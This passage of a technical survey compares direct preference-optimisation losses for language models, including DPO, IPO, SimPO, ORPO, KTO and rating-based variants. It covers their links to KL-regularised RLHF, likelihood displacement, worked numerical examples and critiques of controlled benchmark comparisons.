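This shifts the logistic loss in the same way as Mohri and Zhong's margin, with m depending on the pair. When the preference probabilities are known, the optimal δ rises by m/β. In the example, any m above 0.1 reverses the ranking, and m = 0.2 gives δ = 1. A large enough γ makes δ positive for every pair in the dataset.

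The formula for m is hard to apply to whole responses. If a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, 1/π_ref is about 10⁶⁰. With γ = 0.25, the value used in the paper's main experiments, the gradient weight would be 1 at any margin training could reach. A practical implementation would have to rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

A variant called E-CPOC imposes a minimum δ on every pair as a hard constraint and still needs no reward model. The paper gives guarantees for it but no experiments.

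CPO did slightly better than DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to user queries, was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%.

The gap was wider when the paper deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

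| Share of the data used to damage the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO evidently depends less on a good reference. Replacing negative values of δ_ref with zero in the DPO loss was not enough to achieve this, since that baseline scored 23.9% in a separate test where CPO scored 34.0%. The experiments don't include RLHF with the same damaged reference, so they can't show that DPO is worse than RLHF here. CPO also has a different objective, which accepts a larger KL divergence in return for the correct ranking.

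### When both responses become less likely

A margin fixes only the ratio of two probabilities. The first two policies below are the reference and the trained policy from the earlier example of a margin of 1.10, and policy B has the same margin:

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Rejected response | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All other responses | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

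Policies A and B both make the preferred response 1.5 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss on this pair whether f is logistic, squared or hinge. But under policy B the preferred response has lost 70% of its original probability, and the policy puts nearly all its probability on responses that no rater has compared.

Adding the same constant to the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. It allows likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability during training while the margin grows. Guo and colleagues describe falls in both probabilities as a frequently reported effect of DPO.

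With one label per pair, the logistic loss approaches zero as the margin grows without bound, which happens if the rejected response's probability falls fast enough relative to the preferred one's. The preferred response's probability can still be one in a million, or approach zero too. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites *Robust Preference Optimization*, by Fisch and colleagues, as showing that DPO often yields such degenerate policies. IPO's finite target doesn't rule them out, because it fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities.

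### Why would training lower both?

The loss permits policy B but does not explain why training would move towards it. If every response had its own logit, as in a tabular policy, a DPO update on one pair would raise the preferred response's logit and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. This would always raise the preferred response's probability. A fall in that probability must therefore come from updates on other pairs or from parameters that the responses share.

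Similarity between the responses is one possible cause. Suppose a harmful request has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference. The preferred answer is a refusal with one apology, the rejected answer is a refusal with two, and a third answer, which isn't in the dataset, complies without apologising. The policy has one parameter θ and gives an answer with k apologies a probability proportional to e^(θk). The margin is then −θ, so the only way to increase it is to lower θ, which makes both refusals less likely. With β = 1, the losses lead to these policies:

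| Loss | θ | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Compliant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IPO | −1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| DPO | −∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training a policy to prefer one refusal over another has taught it to comply with the request. IPO limits this effect when β is 1, but when β is 0.1, its target margin is 10 and the compliant answer has a probability of more than 99.99%.

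The same thing can happen with more features. Let φ(y) be the feature vector of response y in a log-linear policy. A small update on the pair (y_w, y_l) changes the logit of any response y in proportion to the inner product of φ(y) with φ(y_w) − φ(y_l). The preferred response's logit therefore falls if φ(y_w) has a larger inner product with φ(y_l) than with itself. Guo and colleagues list several explanations from earlier research, including similarity between the embeddings of the two responses, which is the neural-network counterpart of this condition.

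Another proposed explanation is the squeezing effect, which can occur when training lowers the probability of a rejected token. A gradient step that lowers one token's log probability raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a step of size 1 lowers the third token's log probability. The new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second token also loses probability because the most likely token gains so much. If the preferred response contains the second token, that response becomes less likely.

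The third explanation is that the probabilities in a pair change at unequal rates. Reducing the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 increases the margin by 0.69, while raising the preferred response's from 0.10 to 0.11 increases it by only 0.10. The loss is therefore more sensitive to changes in the probability of the less likely response, which is usually the rejected one later in training.

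Guo and colleagues object that such accounts of training dynamics overlook the loss itself. The two explanations are compatible, since the loss does not fix the overall level of the probabilities and the dynamics determine which way it drifts. Guo and colleagues expect it to drift downwards. A fine-tuned model gives sensible responses far more probability than meaningless text, so forgetting tends to lower the probability of sensible responses, and DPO's gradient does not raise it again once the margin is large.

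### When is a fall harmless?

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective can give both responses in a pair a lower probability than the reference model does. Its log ratio for a response is r/β − log Z, so the probability falls for every response whose reward is less than β log Z. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, response B is better than C, but training should reduce B from 0.30 to 0.17 and C from 0.20 to 0.04, because A is better than both. A fall is harmless, or even desirable, when the probability goes to better responses. This is likely if a weak model wrote the dataset and the policy can already do better.

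A fall in the preferred response's probability can also undo earlier memorisation. Developers sometimes fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses from the same dataset, which makes those exact texts unusually likely. If preference training then moves some of that probability to paraphrases, the model's answers may be just as good.

The size of the fall in a response's probability can also be misleading. If each of a response's 200 tokens becomes 5% less likely, the probability of the whole response falls by a factor of about 29,000.

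In the refusal example, by contrast, the probability moves to a harmful answer. The probabilities of the stored responses fall in both cases, so developers have to sample from the policy and judge its outputs to tell which has happened.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy adds −λ log π_θ(y_w | x) to the preference loss, much as SLiC-HF adds a cross-entropy term. In the refusal example with λ = 1, DPO no longer collapses but stops at θ ≈ −0.57, where the compliant answer has a probability of 0.53. IPO stops at θ ≈ −0.77, and the probability of the compliant answer falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The improvement is limited because this policy can't increase the margin without making the preferred refusal less likely.

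The supervised term is a drawback when the preferred response is mediocre, because it raises that response's probability even if better ones exist. Guo and colleagues similarly object that extra supervised signals may compromise the original aim of preference training.

DPO-Positive, proposed by Arka Pal and colleagues in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

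ρ − λ max(0, log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_w | x)])

The penalty is zero unless the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Below that point, with λ = 5, a fall of 1 in the preferred response's log probability reduces the adjusted margin by 6 instead of 1. Both responses can still become less likely, but the adjusted margin is positive only if the rejected response's log probability falls more than six times as far. Like the likelihood term, the penalty raises the loss even when the fall would have been harmless.

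### Restoring the full regulariser

Guo and colleagues instead trace the problem to a regulariser hidden inside DPO. If a fraction p of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, the expected logistic loss for the pair is

−(p − ½)u + log cosh(u/2) + log 2

The first term contains the preference p, and lowering it pushes the margin u towards the majority's choice. The second term is zero at u = 0 and grows in both directions, so lowering it pulls the margin back towards zero. It equals the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(u). Because the second term doesn't depend on p, developers can calculate it for any two responses, including ones no rater has seen.

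Standard DPO calculates both terms only on the labelled pairs, so this regulariser, like the average squared margin, can't show that the probabilities of both labelled responses have fallen. If it is calculated over all responses, it penalises every policy other than the reference.

With the full regulariser, Guo and colleagues prove that any optimal policy has a constant C such that

- π*(y) / π_ref(y) = C for responses that are unlabelled or have an average win rate of one half;
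- the ratio is above C for labelled responses that win more often than this;
- the ratio is below C for labelled responses that win less often.

The ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference must average 1 over responses drawn from the reference. With a single labelled pair, the preferred response has the highest ratio, so its probability must rise. With many pairs, the probabilities of some preferred responses can still fall.

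Calculating the full regulariser would require going through every possible response. Sampling extra responses would give an estimate, but Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text takes 10 to 100 times the computing resources of training on it. Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), groups all the unlabelled responses into one hyper response, whose probability can be calculated without sampling as 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

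In the example with policies A and B, the third row of the table is the hyper response. With β = 1 and equal weights for the three possible pairs, the regulariser is 0.23 for policy A and 1.09 for policy B. The preference term is the same for both, so policy A has the lower PRO loss.

For real text, the labelled responses have a tiny share of the total probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under any ordinary policy, and its log ratio is close to zero. In effect, PRO penalises changes in each labelled response's own log ratio, which prevents the two from falling together. But it can't distinguish between good and bad responses among those that make up the hyper response.

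PRO also needs a sufficiently large coefficient α on the regulariser, or there may be no optimum. For example, if the dataset contains one labelled pair and the regulariser's sampling distribution gives the preferred response a weight of 1%, the optimality condition requires α to be above 25. With a smaller α, the preference term outweighs the regulariser and the margin can grow without limit, as in ordinary DPO.

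Guo and colleagues report that PRO reduced the underdetermination in their experiments and performed at least as well as DPO. Because the preference term depends only on a score for each response, PRO can also use ratings of single responses. It performed about as well with 100 undesirable responses for every desirable one as with equal numbers of each.

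## What changes when the margin itself is redefined?

DPO, IPO and GPO's version of SLiC apply different functions f to the same quantity, the scaled margin u. Many later methods change that quantity. Most of them fit the form

f(s(y_w) − s(y_l) − γ)

where s gives each response a score and γ is an offset that the difference in scores has to overcome. Papers often call γ a margin or target margin, but here "margin" still means ρ. The older losses also fit this form:

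| Method | Score s(y) | Offset γ | f(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)] | 0 | log(1 + e^(−z)) |
| IPO | β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)] | 1 | z² |
| SLiC, GPO version | β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)] | 1 | max(0, −z) |
| SLiC-HF, without its supervised term | log π_θ(y) | δ | max(0, −z) |

The proof of the equivalence theorem equates each pair's scaled margin with a difference in rewards. This step doesn't depend on f, so changing f preserves the link to the KL-regularised objective. Adding an offset also preserves the link, provided the offset doesn't depend on the policy. The link no longer holds when the score is not β times the log ratio.

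### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log probability per token:

s(y) = (β / |y|) log π_θ(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. SimPO uses the logistic f, a positive constant γ and no reference policy. Meng and colleagues argue that DPO trains a ratio of two models, although only one generates text. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log probability.

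Dividing by length changes how much each token counts in the gradient. Take a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 50. Each token's log probability enters the difference in scores with these coefficients:

| | DPO, β = 0.1 | SimPO, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each preferred token | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Each rejected token | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| Whole preferred response | 20 | 2 |
| Whole rejected response | −5 | −2 |

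Under DPO, raising the log probability of every preferred token by 0.1 increases u by 2, while lowering every rejected token's by 0.1 increases it by only 0.5. The longer response therefore dominates the update. Under SimPO, either change increases the difference by 0.2, and a token in the short response counts four times as much as one in the long response.

Length normalisation matters more without a reference model, because longer responses then start with much lower scores, whereas under DPO both scores start at zero. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalisation from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between average log probability and response length was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.34 with it and 0.59 for DPO.

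*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO's ranking as aligned with the likelihood ranking at generation time, which is true only of likelihood per token. SimPO scores a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.55 higher than a 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but the model is nearly 10³⁷ times as likely to produce the shorter one.

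### What length normalisation does to the objective

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference and divides the log ratio by length:

s(y) = (β / |y|) log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This score still has a closed-form link to a regularised objective, but not to one with a KL penalty. The penalty is β times

Σ (1/|y|) [π(y) log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) − π(y) + π_ref(y)]

Each term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The derivative of a term with respect to π(y) is the log ratio divided by |y|, so at the optimum the score equals the reward minus a constant c:

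π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(|y| (r(y) − c) / β)

The value of c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because the penalty is smaller for changes to long responses, the same reward changes their probabilities more. With β = 2 and a reward 0.02 above c, a 50-token response becomes 1.6 times as likely and a 200-token response 7.4 times as likely.

Removing π_ref from this formula gives the policy that corresponds to SimPO's score when γ = 0, with no term for the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the tendency of language models to retain what they know. They report a reasonably small KL divergence, measured on preferred responses from held-out data. Like the offline regulariser, that measurement can miss changes in the policy's own responses. They acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

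Dropping the reference model also cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% in tests. The memory saving disappears if developers compute DPO's reference probabilities separately.

### Odds ratios and supervised terms

Two other methods drop the reference model and add a supervised term. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivated one of them, *ORPO*, by showing that supervised fine-tuning of a 350-million-parameter model on preferred responses alone also raised the log probabilities of the rejected responses. The two responses in a pair share much of their style and subject, and cross-entropy has no term that lowers the rejected one's probability.

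Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds such a term, so that one training stage does the work of two. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, exp[(1/|y|) log π_θ(y | x)]. The loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log [p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w))] − log [p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l))])

The score is the log odds of p, the length-normalised probability of the response. Without length normalisation, the odds would be practically equal to the probability, because a whole response may have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which makes 1 − p practically 1.

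The derivative of the log odds with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. The preference term therefore produces the largest gradients for responses whose tokens the model already assigns high probability. Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but their formula implies the opposite. They give the preference term a small weight, λ, of between 0.1 and 0.25 for models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters.

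ORPO has no closed-form link to the KL-regularised objective. Its supervised term ties the policy to the preferred responses instead of to a reference model.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, start from DPO and make the reference uniform. A uniform reference gives both responses the same probability, so it cancels. With a supervised term added, the loss is

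−log σ(β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x)) − log π_θ(y_w | x)

Xu et al. designed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation, where human translations were often not the best available. For each sentence they collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own earlier model. Two automatic evaluators scored all three, and the best translation became the preferred response and the worst became the rejected one.

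The loss does not normalise the score by length. The lack of normalisation probably matters less in translation than in chat, because translations of the same sentence tend to be similar in length. In Meng and colleagues' chat experiments, models trained with this loss wrote responses about 50% longer than those trained with SimPO.

Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference by proving that, up to a constant, the new loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss whose reference is the ideal policy behind the preferred responses. This is weak support, because a bound of the same form exists for any reference. Changing the reference shifts each pair's score difference by a fixed amount, and the loss changes by no more than that amount because the logistic curve is never steeper than 1.

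With a uniform reference, the preference term (without the supervised term) corresponds to maximising expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. That objective encourages variety rather than closeness to the starting model. Xu and colleagues also trained only 0.1% of the model's parameters, which probably helped limit drift.

CPO can stand for this method, contrastive preference optimisation, or for constrained preference optimisation, from *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The constrained method keeps the reference policy and adds an offset. Comparisons of preference losses, such as those in *RainbowPO* and by Meng and colleagues, use CPO to mean the contrastive method.

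### Offsets that fit into the reward

Meng and colleagues set SimPO's γ between 0.3 and 1.6. As they raised γ, the score ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but the model's responses first improved and then got worse. The average log likelihood of the preferred responses also fell, which resembles likelihood displacement.

An offset can also vary between pairs. R-DPO, one of the methods in Meng and colleagues' comparison, uses response length to discourage long answers:

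−log σ(u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

A longer preferred response needs a smaller margin, and a shorter one needs a larger margin. The effect on the optimal policy is easy to calculate, because the offset is a difference h(y_w) − h(y_l) with h(y) = −α|y|. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, the population optimum satisfies

u − [h(y_w) − h(y_l)] = r(y_w) − r(y_l)

The resulting policy is optimal for the ordinary KL-regularised objective with reward r + h. R-DPO therefore corresponds to RLHF with a penalty of α per token.

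A constant γ can't be absorbed into the reward this way, because when two raters disagree about a pair, the constant favours y₁ in one record and y₂ in the other, whereas h(y₁) − h(y₂) keeps its sign. With the DPO score, a constant offset leaves the equivalence theorem intact but changes the fitted rewards, as Mohri and Zhong's margin does.

### Offsets from ratings

A label shows which response is better but not by how much. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use ratings to supply the missing information. Their method, ODPO, minimises

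−log σ(u − Δ), with Δ = α g(rating of y_w − rating of y_l)

where g is an increasing function. The derivation adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry probability is then the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher, and ODPO uses the probability that it is higher by more than Δ. With Δ = 0, this is DPO.

Suppose one pair has ratings of 9 and 3, another has ratings of 7 and 6, α is 0.5 and g leaves the gap unchanged. The offsets are then 3 and 0.5. At the start of training, DPO gives both pairs a gradient weight of 0.50, while ODPO gives them 0.95 and 0.62.

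The offset doesn't tell training where to stop, because the logistic loss still has no finite optimum for a single label. A squared loss can use the rating gap as a target. Distilled DPO, the reward-distillation method from *Robust Preference Optimization*, minimises (u − Δ)². These are the slopes of the two losses when Δ = 3:

| u | Logistic with offset | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | −6 |
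| 3 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.05 | +6 |
| 10 | −0.001 | +14 |

At u = 3, the logistic loss still pushes the margin up at half its maximum strength, while the squared loss no longer pushes it up and pushes it back down if it overshoots.

### A guarantee for rating information

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive a rating offset from a modified RLHF objective. They add the rating r̂ to the unknown reward r, weighted by β/β₁, and maximise

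E[r(x, y) + (β/β₁) r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β + r̂/β₁). Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives their method, RDPO:

−log σ(u − (β/β₁)[r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)])

This is ODPO with α = β/β₁ and a linear g, so the closed-form link still holds. If the ratings equal the true rewards, they enter the optimum twice, which is equivalent to replacing β with ββ₁/(β + β₁). Viano and colleagues used β = β₁ = 0.1 in their main experiments, which would give an effective coefficient of 0.05. The DPO runs used 0.1, so part of any difference in results may come from weaker regularisation.

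Their theorem bounds RDPO's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective, measured with that smaller coefficient. The shortfall is at most of order

√(C × min(E_DPO, E_rating))

C is a coverage constant for the whole policy class. E_rating is the mean squared error of the rating gaps on pairs like those in the dataset, and E_DPO is the corresponding error bound for learning from comparisons alone:

E_DPO ∝ R² e^(4R) log(|Π| / δ) / N

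Here N is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of available policies and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The exponential factor arises because raters almost always agree when two rewards are far apart, so their labels reveal little about the size of the gap. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies e^(4R) by about 3,000. With accurate ratings, the bound avoids this factor, and with inaccurate ratings it is no worse than DPO's.

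The guarantee needs strong assumptions. Raters must follow the Bradley–Terry model, both responses must come independently from the same distribution, and the policy class must contain the optimum for every bounded reward. β₁ must equal β × E_rating / E_DPO, which requires knowing how accurate the ratings are. In practice, Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and reused the best. The theorem also restricts training to policies whose implied reward differences stay between −R and R, which prevents the unlimited overshoot that the logistic loss would otherwise allow. A penalty that encouraged policies to stay within this range improved their results on two of the models.

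Corrupting the ratings by swapping the two scores in up to 30% of the training pairs had almost no effect on RDPO with β₁ = 1/10, but its performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40.

A second method, ML-RDPO, treats the ratings as extra data about the reward. It assumes that each rating gap equals the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise with variance V, independent of the label. The loss is

−log σ(u) + (u − Δ)² / (2V), where Δ is the rating gap

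The squared term gives every rated pair a finite target, and pairs without ratings can still contribute through the first term. The loss for a rated pair is smallest at u = Δ + Vσ(−u), so the label moves the target by at most V. Viano and colleagues used V = 0.01, which makes the target almost the same as under Distilled DPO.

Putting the rating offset into the squared loss gives RIPO. Its target exceeds the weighted rating gap by a constant, so the preference label still affects the loss when the ratings are equal. The names are easy to confuse. RDPO uses ratings, R-DPO penalises length, and rDPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, handles wrong labels.

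### Single labels instead of pairs

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, such as answers that users gave a thumbs up or down, instead of on pairs. The method draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people value an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

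In KTO, the outcome is a response's log ratio, a(y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, which implementations have to estimate. The value of a response is

- λ_D σ(β(a(y) − z₀)) if it is desirable;
- λ_U σ(β(z₀ − a(y))) if it is undesirable.

*MR-Align* (2025) writes the loss as the average over the dataset of λ minus this value. Meng and colleagues print the undesirable term with the opposite sign, so minimising their version would make undesirable responses more likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate when a dataset has far more labels of one type.

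The closed-form solution explains the choice of z₀. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, a(y) is r(y)/β − log Z, and the KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the policy's responses. Subtracting one from the other removes log Z:

β(a(y) − z₀) = r(y) − E[r(y′)], with y′ drawn from the policy

KTO scores a response by how much its implied reward exceeds the policy's average, whereas DPO compares the response with one other. This is only an interpretation of the score, however, and the policy with the lowest KTO loss is not guaranteed to be the RLHF optimum.

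The value function makes the loss non-convex. Its gradient is largest at the reference point and falls to about 7% of that maximum when β(a(y) − z₀) is 4 or −4. Like the Savage loss, KTO therefore gives little weight to responses that the policy rates very differently from their labels. This helps when those labels are wrong but slows learning when they are right.

KTO also handles disagreement differently from DPO. Suppose a fraction p of raters call a response desirable, and λ_D = λ_U = 1. With t = β(a(y) − z₀), the expected loss is

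p + (1 − 2p) σ(t)

With z₀ held fixed, the expected loss always falls as t grows if p is above one half, and always rises if p is below it. No finite t is therefore optimal for either a 51% or a 99% majority, whereas DPO's optimal margin is finite in both cases. In practice, the shrinking gradient and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 limit how far t moves.

KTO evaluates each response separately, so it leaves the likelihoods of the responses less underdetermined than pairwise losses do. In the earlier example, policies A and B have the same margin, but B makes both labelled responses much less likely. With β = 1, the KTO loss is 0.37 for A and 0.44 for B.

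Ethayarajh and colleagues apply KTO to preference data by splitting each pair into two single examples. This discards information when both responses are good, because the slightly worse one becomes an undesirable example.

Implicit Preference Optimization changes the source of the preference labels but keeps the ordinary DPO loss. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model generate several responses, then ask the same model whether each one is suitable. The response with the highest probability of "Yes" becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The method shares an abbreviation with Identity Preference Optimization but does not use its squared loss.

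### A loss found by automated search

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, kept the scaled margin and searched for a better f. GPT-4 wrote a candidate loss as computer code. The system checked that the code ran, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the loss and measured the model's score on MT-Bench. GPT-4 received the score and proposed the next candidate. After about 100 candidates, Lu and colleagues tested the best ones on other tasks and chose a loss that they named DiscoPOP:

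f(u) = (1 − σ(u/τ)) log(1 + e^(−u)) + σ(u/τ) e^(−u)

The loss is close to the logistic loss when u is clearly negative and close to the exponential loss when u is clearly positive. The constant τ determines how quickly it shifts from one to the other as u increases.

The blend is not convex, although both of its components are. At u = 0 the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is 0.69, so shifting weight from the logistic to the exponential raises the total. With τ = 0.05, the blended loss has a local minimum of 0.786 at u ≈ −0.12, rises to 0.878 at u ≈ 0.07 and then falls. Its slope at zero is +0.78, which violates the requirement that f′(0) be negative. The first gradient step on a single pair would therefore move the policy towards the rejected response.

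The trained models still improved. One possible reason is that the hump is narrow. With β = 0.05, it ends at a margin of about 1.4, and updates on other pairs can easily move the log probability of a whole response by more than that. Beyond the hump, the optimum is close to DPO's. If 80% of raters prefer y₁, the best u is about 1.57 under DiscoPOP and 1.39 under DPO.

DiscoPOP is still linked to the KL-regularised objective, since the equivalence theorem doesn't require a convex f. But it lacks the guarantee, which convex losses provide for tabular policies, that training won't stop at a local minimum that isn't global.

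PADLL, another candidate that did well on the other tasks, multiplies the logistic loss by 0.9 when the margin is positive and by 0.45 when it is negative. The loss jumps upwards at zero, but this doesn't affect gradient descent, which uses only the slope. The smaller multiplier halves the gradient from pairs in the wrong order, which again resembles the Savage loss.

The search that found DiscoPOP relied on a noisy signal. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, DPO scored 7.89 and DiscoPOP 7.92, and Meng and colleagues found that this benchmark separates preference methods poorly. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches over a family of functions with adjustable parameters instead of code. It tunes the loss on movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, then transfers it to language models. This search changes a different part of the objective, so the paper suggests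 that its results could be combined with DiscoPOP.

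## Which loss performs best in controlled comparisons?

No offline loss consistently performs best when researchers train every method on the same data and tune each one separately. DPO, IPO and SLiC usually reach similar peak quality, though at different values of β. Published results often show larger differences, many of which come from poorly chosen settings, differences in response length or the scoring rule.

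### What a fair comparison needs

All methods should start from the same model and train on the same pairs. Each also needs its own β and learning rate, because a value that suits one loss can be far from optimal for another.

A fair comparison requires equally thorough tuning for every method. Suppose 24 settings of a new method are equally good, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the 24 scores will then be nearly 2 points too high on average, so the new method would seem to beat an identical method that was run only once.

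Runs of the same method give different results, partly because the training data is shuffled randomly, so a comparison needs several runs with different random seeds. The judge that scores the responses should be different from the one that chose the training labels or checkpoints, because otherwise a policy can win by exploiting that judge's errors. The exception is an experiment that defines the judge's preferences as the ground truth.

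Human raters and model judges tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

### Nineteen alternatives to DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 other preference losses using the same code, data and learning rate. The model was Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and the measure of quality was accuracy on its 1,319 test problems. Li trained five times with each loss. These are the results for some of the losses discussed earlier:

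| Loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 |

After correction for 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

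The test is too weak to support the first claim. A loss whose accuracy varied as much as DPO's would have to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the test would usually miss a real gain of 3 or 4 points. Li's estimate that five runs are enough to detect a 1-point difference doesn't fit the standard deviations in the table.

Another problem, which Li found later, is that the training code did not pass the random seed to the component that shuffles the data. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, so it is unclear what caused their accuracy to vary. Li fixed the fault and retrained several methods three times each. IPO then reached 52.2% (standard deviation 0.2) and DPO 49.1% (standard deviation 0.6). This 3-point gap is much smaller than SimPO's deficit, but it is not negligible.

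SimPO's poor result is probably partly due to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. SimPO scores a response by multiplying its average log probability per token by β, so the preferred response's average would have to exceed the rejected one's by 5 to offset γ, which means its tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely on average. In practice, the gradient weight stays near σ(0.5), or 0.62, for almost every pair, and training hardly distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones. *GAW-PO* (2026) takes its SimPO settings from the official implementation, where β is 10 and the required difference is only 0.3.

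With 7 billion parameters and the same β and γ, SimPO moved from last place to first. At this size Li used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. A test with 3 billion parameters found little difference between LoRA and full training, so Li attributes the reversal to model size. The scoring rule matters at least as much. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring also looks for it elsewhere in the text:

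| Method, 7B model | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under flexible scoring, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. Li identifies formatting as the main reason for the reversal. These runs predate the seed fix, so each method's result effectively comes from a single run.

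The differences almost vanished on tasks outside the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models were within 0.54 points of each other on the harder MATH benchmark and within 0.47 points on the average of three general benchmarks. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. However, the general benchmarks provide little evidence about the losses, because no method moved the average more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's.

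### Eight methods with separate tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched more widely over settings, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method in each main test. They also gave every method the same supervised fine-tuning stage, including ORPO, which normally combines this stage with preference training.

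Gorbatovski and colleagues divided eight losses into pairwise and pointwise groups. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend on the difference between two responses' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's without relying only on the gap between them.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the methods were nearly tied. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-4o compared 500 of its summaries with those in the dataset:

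| Method | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% |
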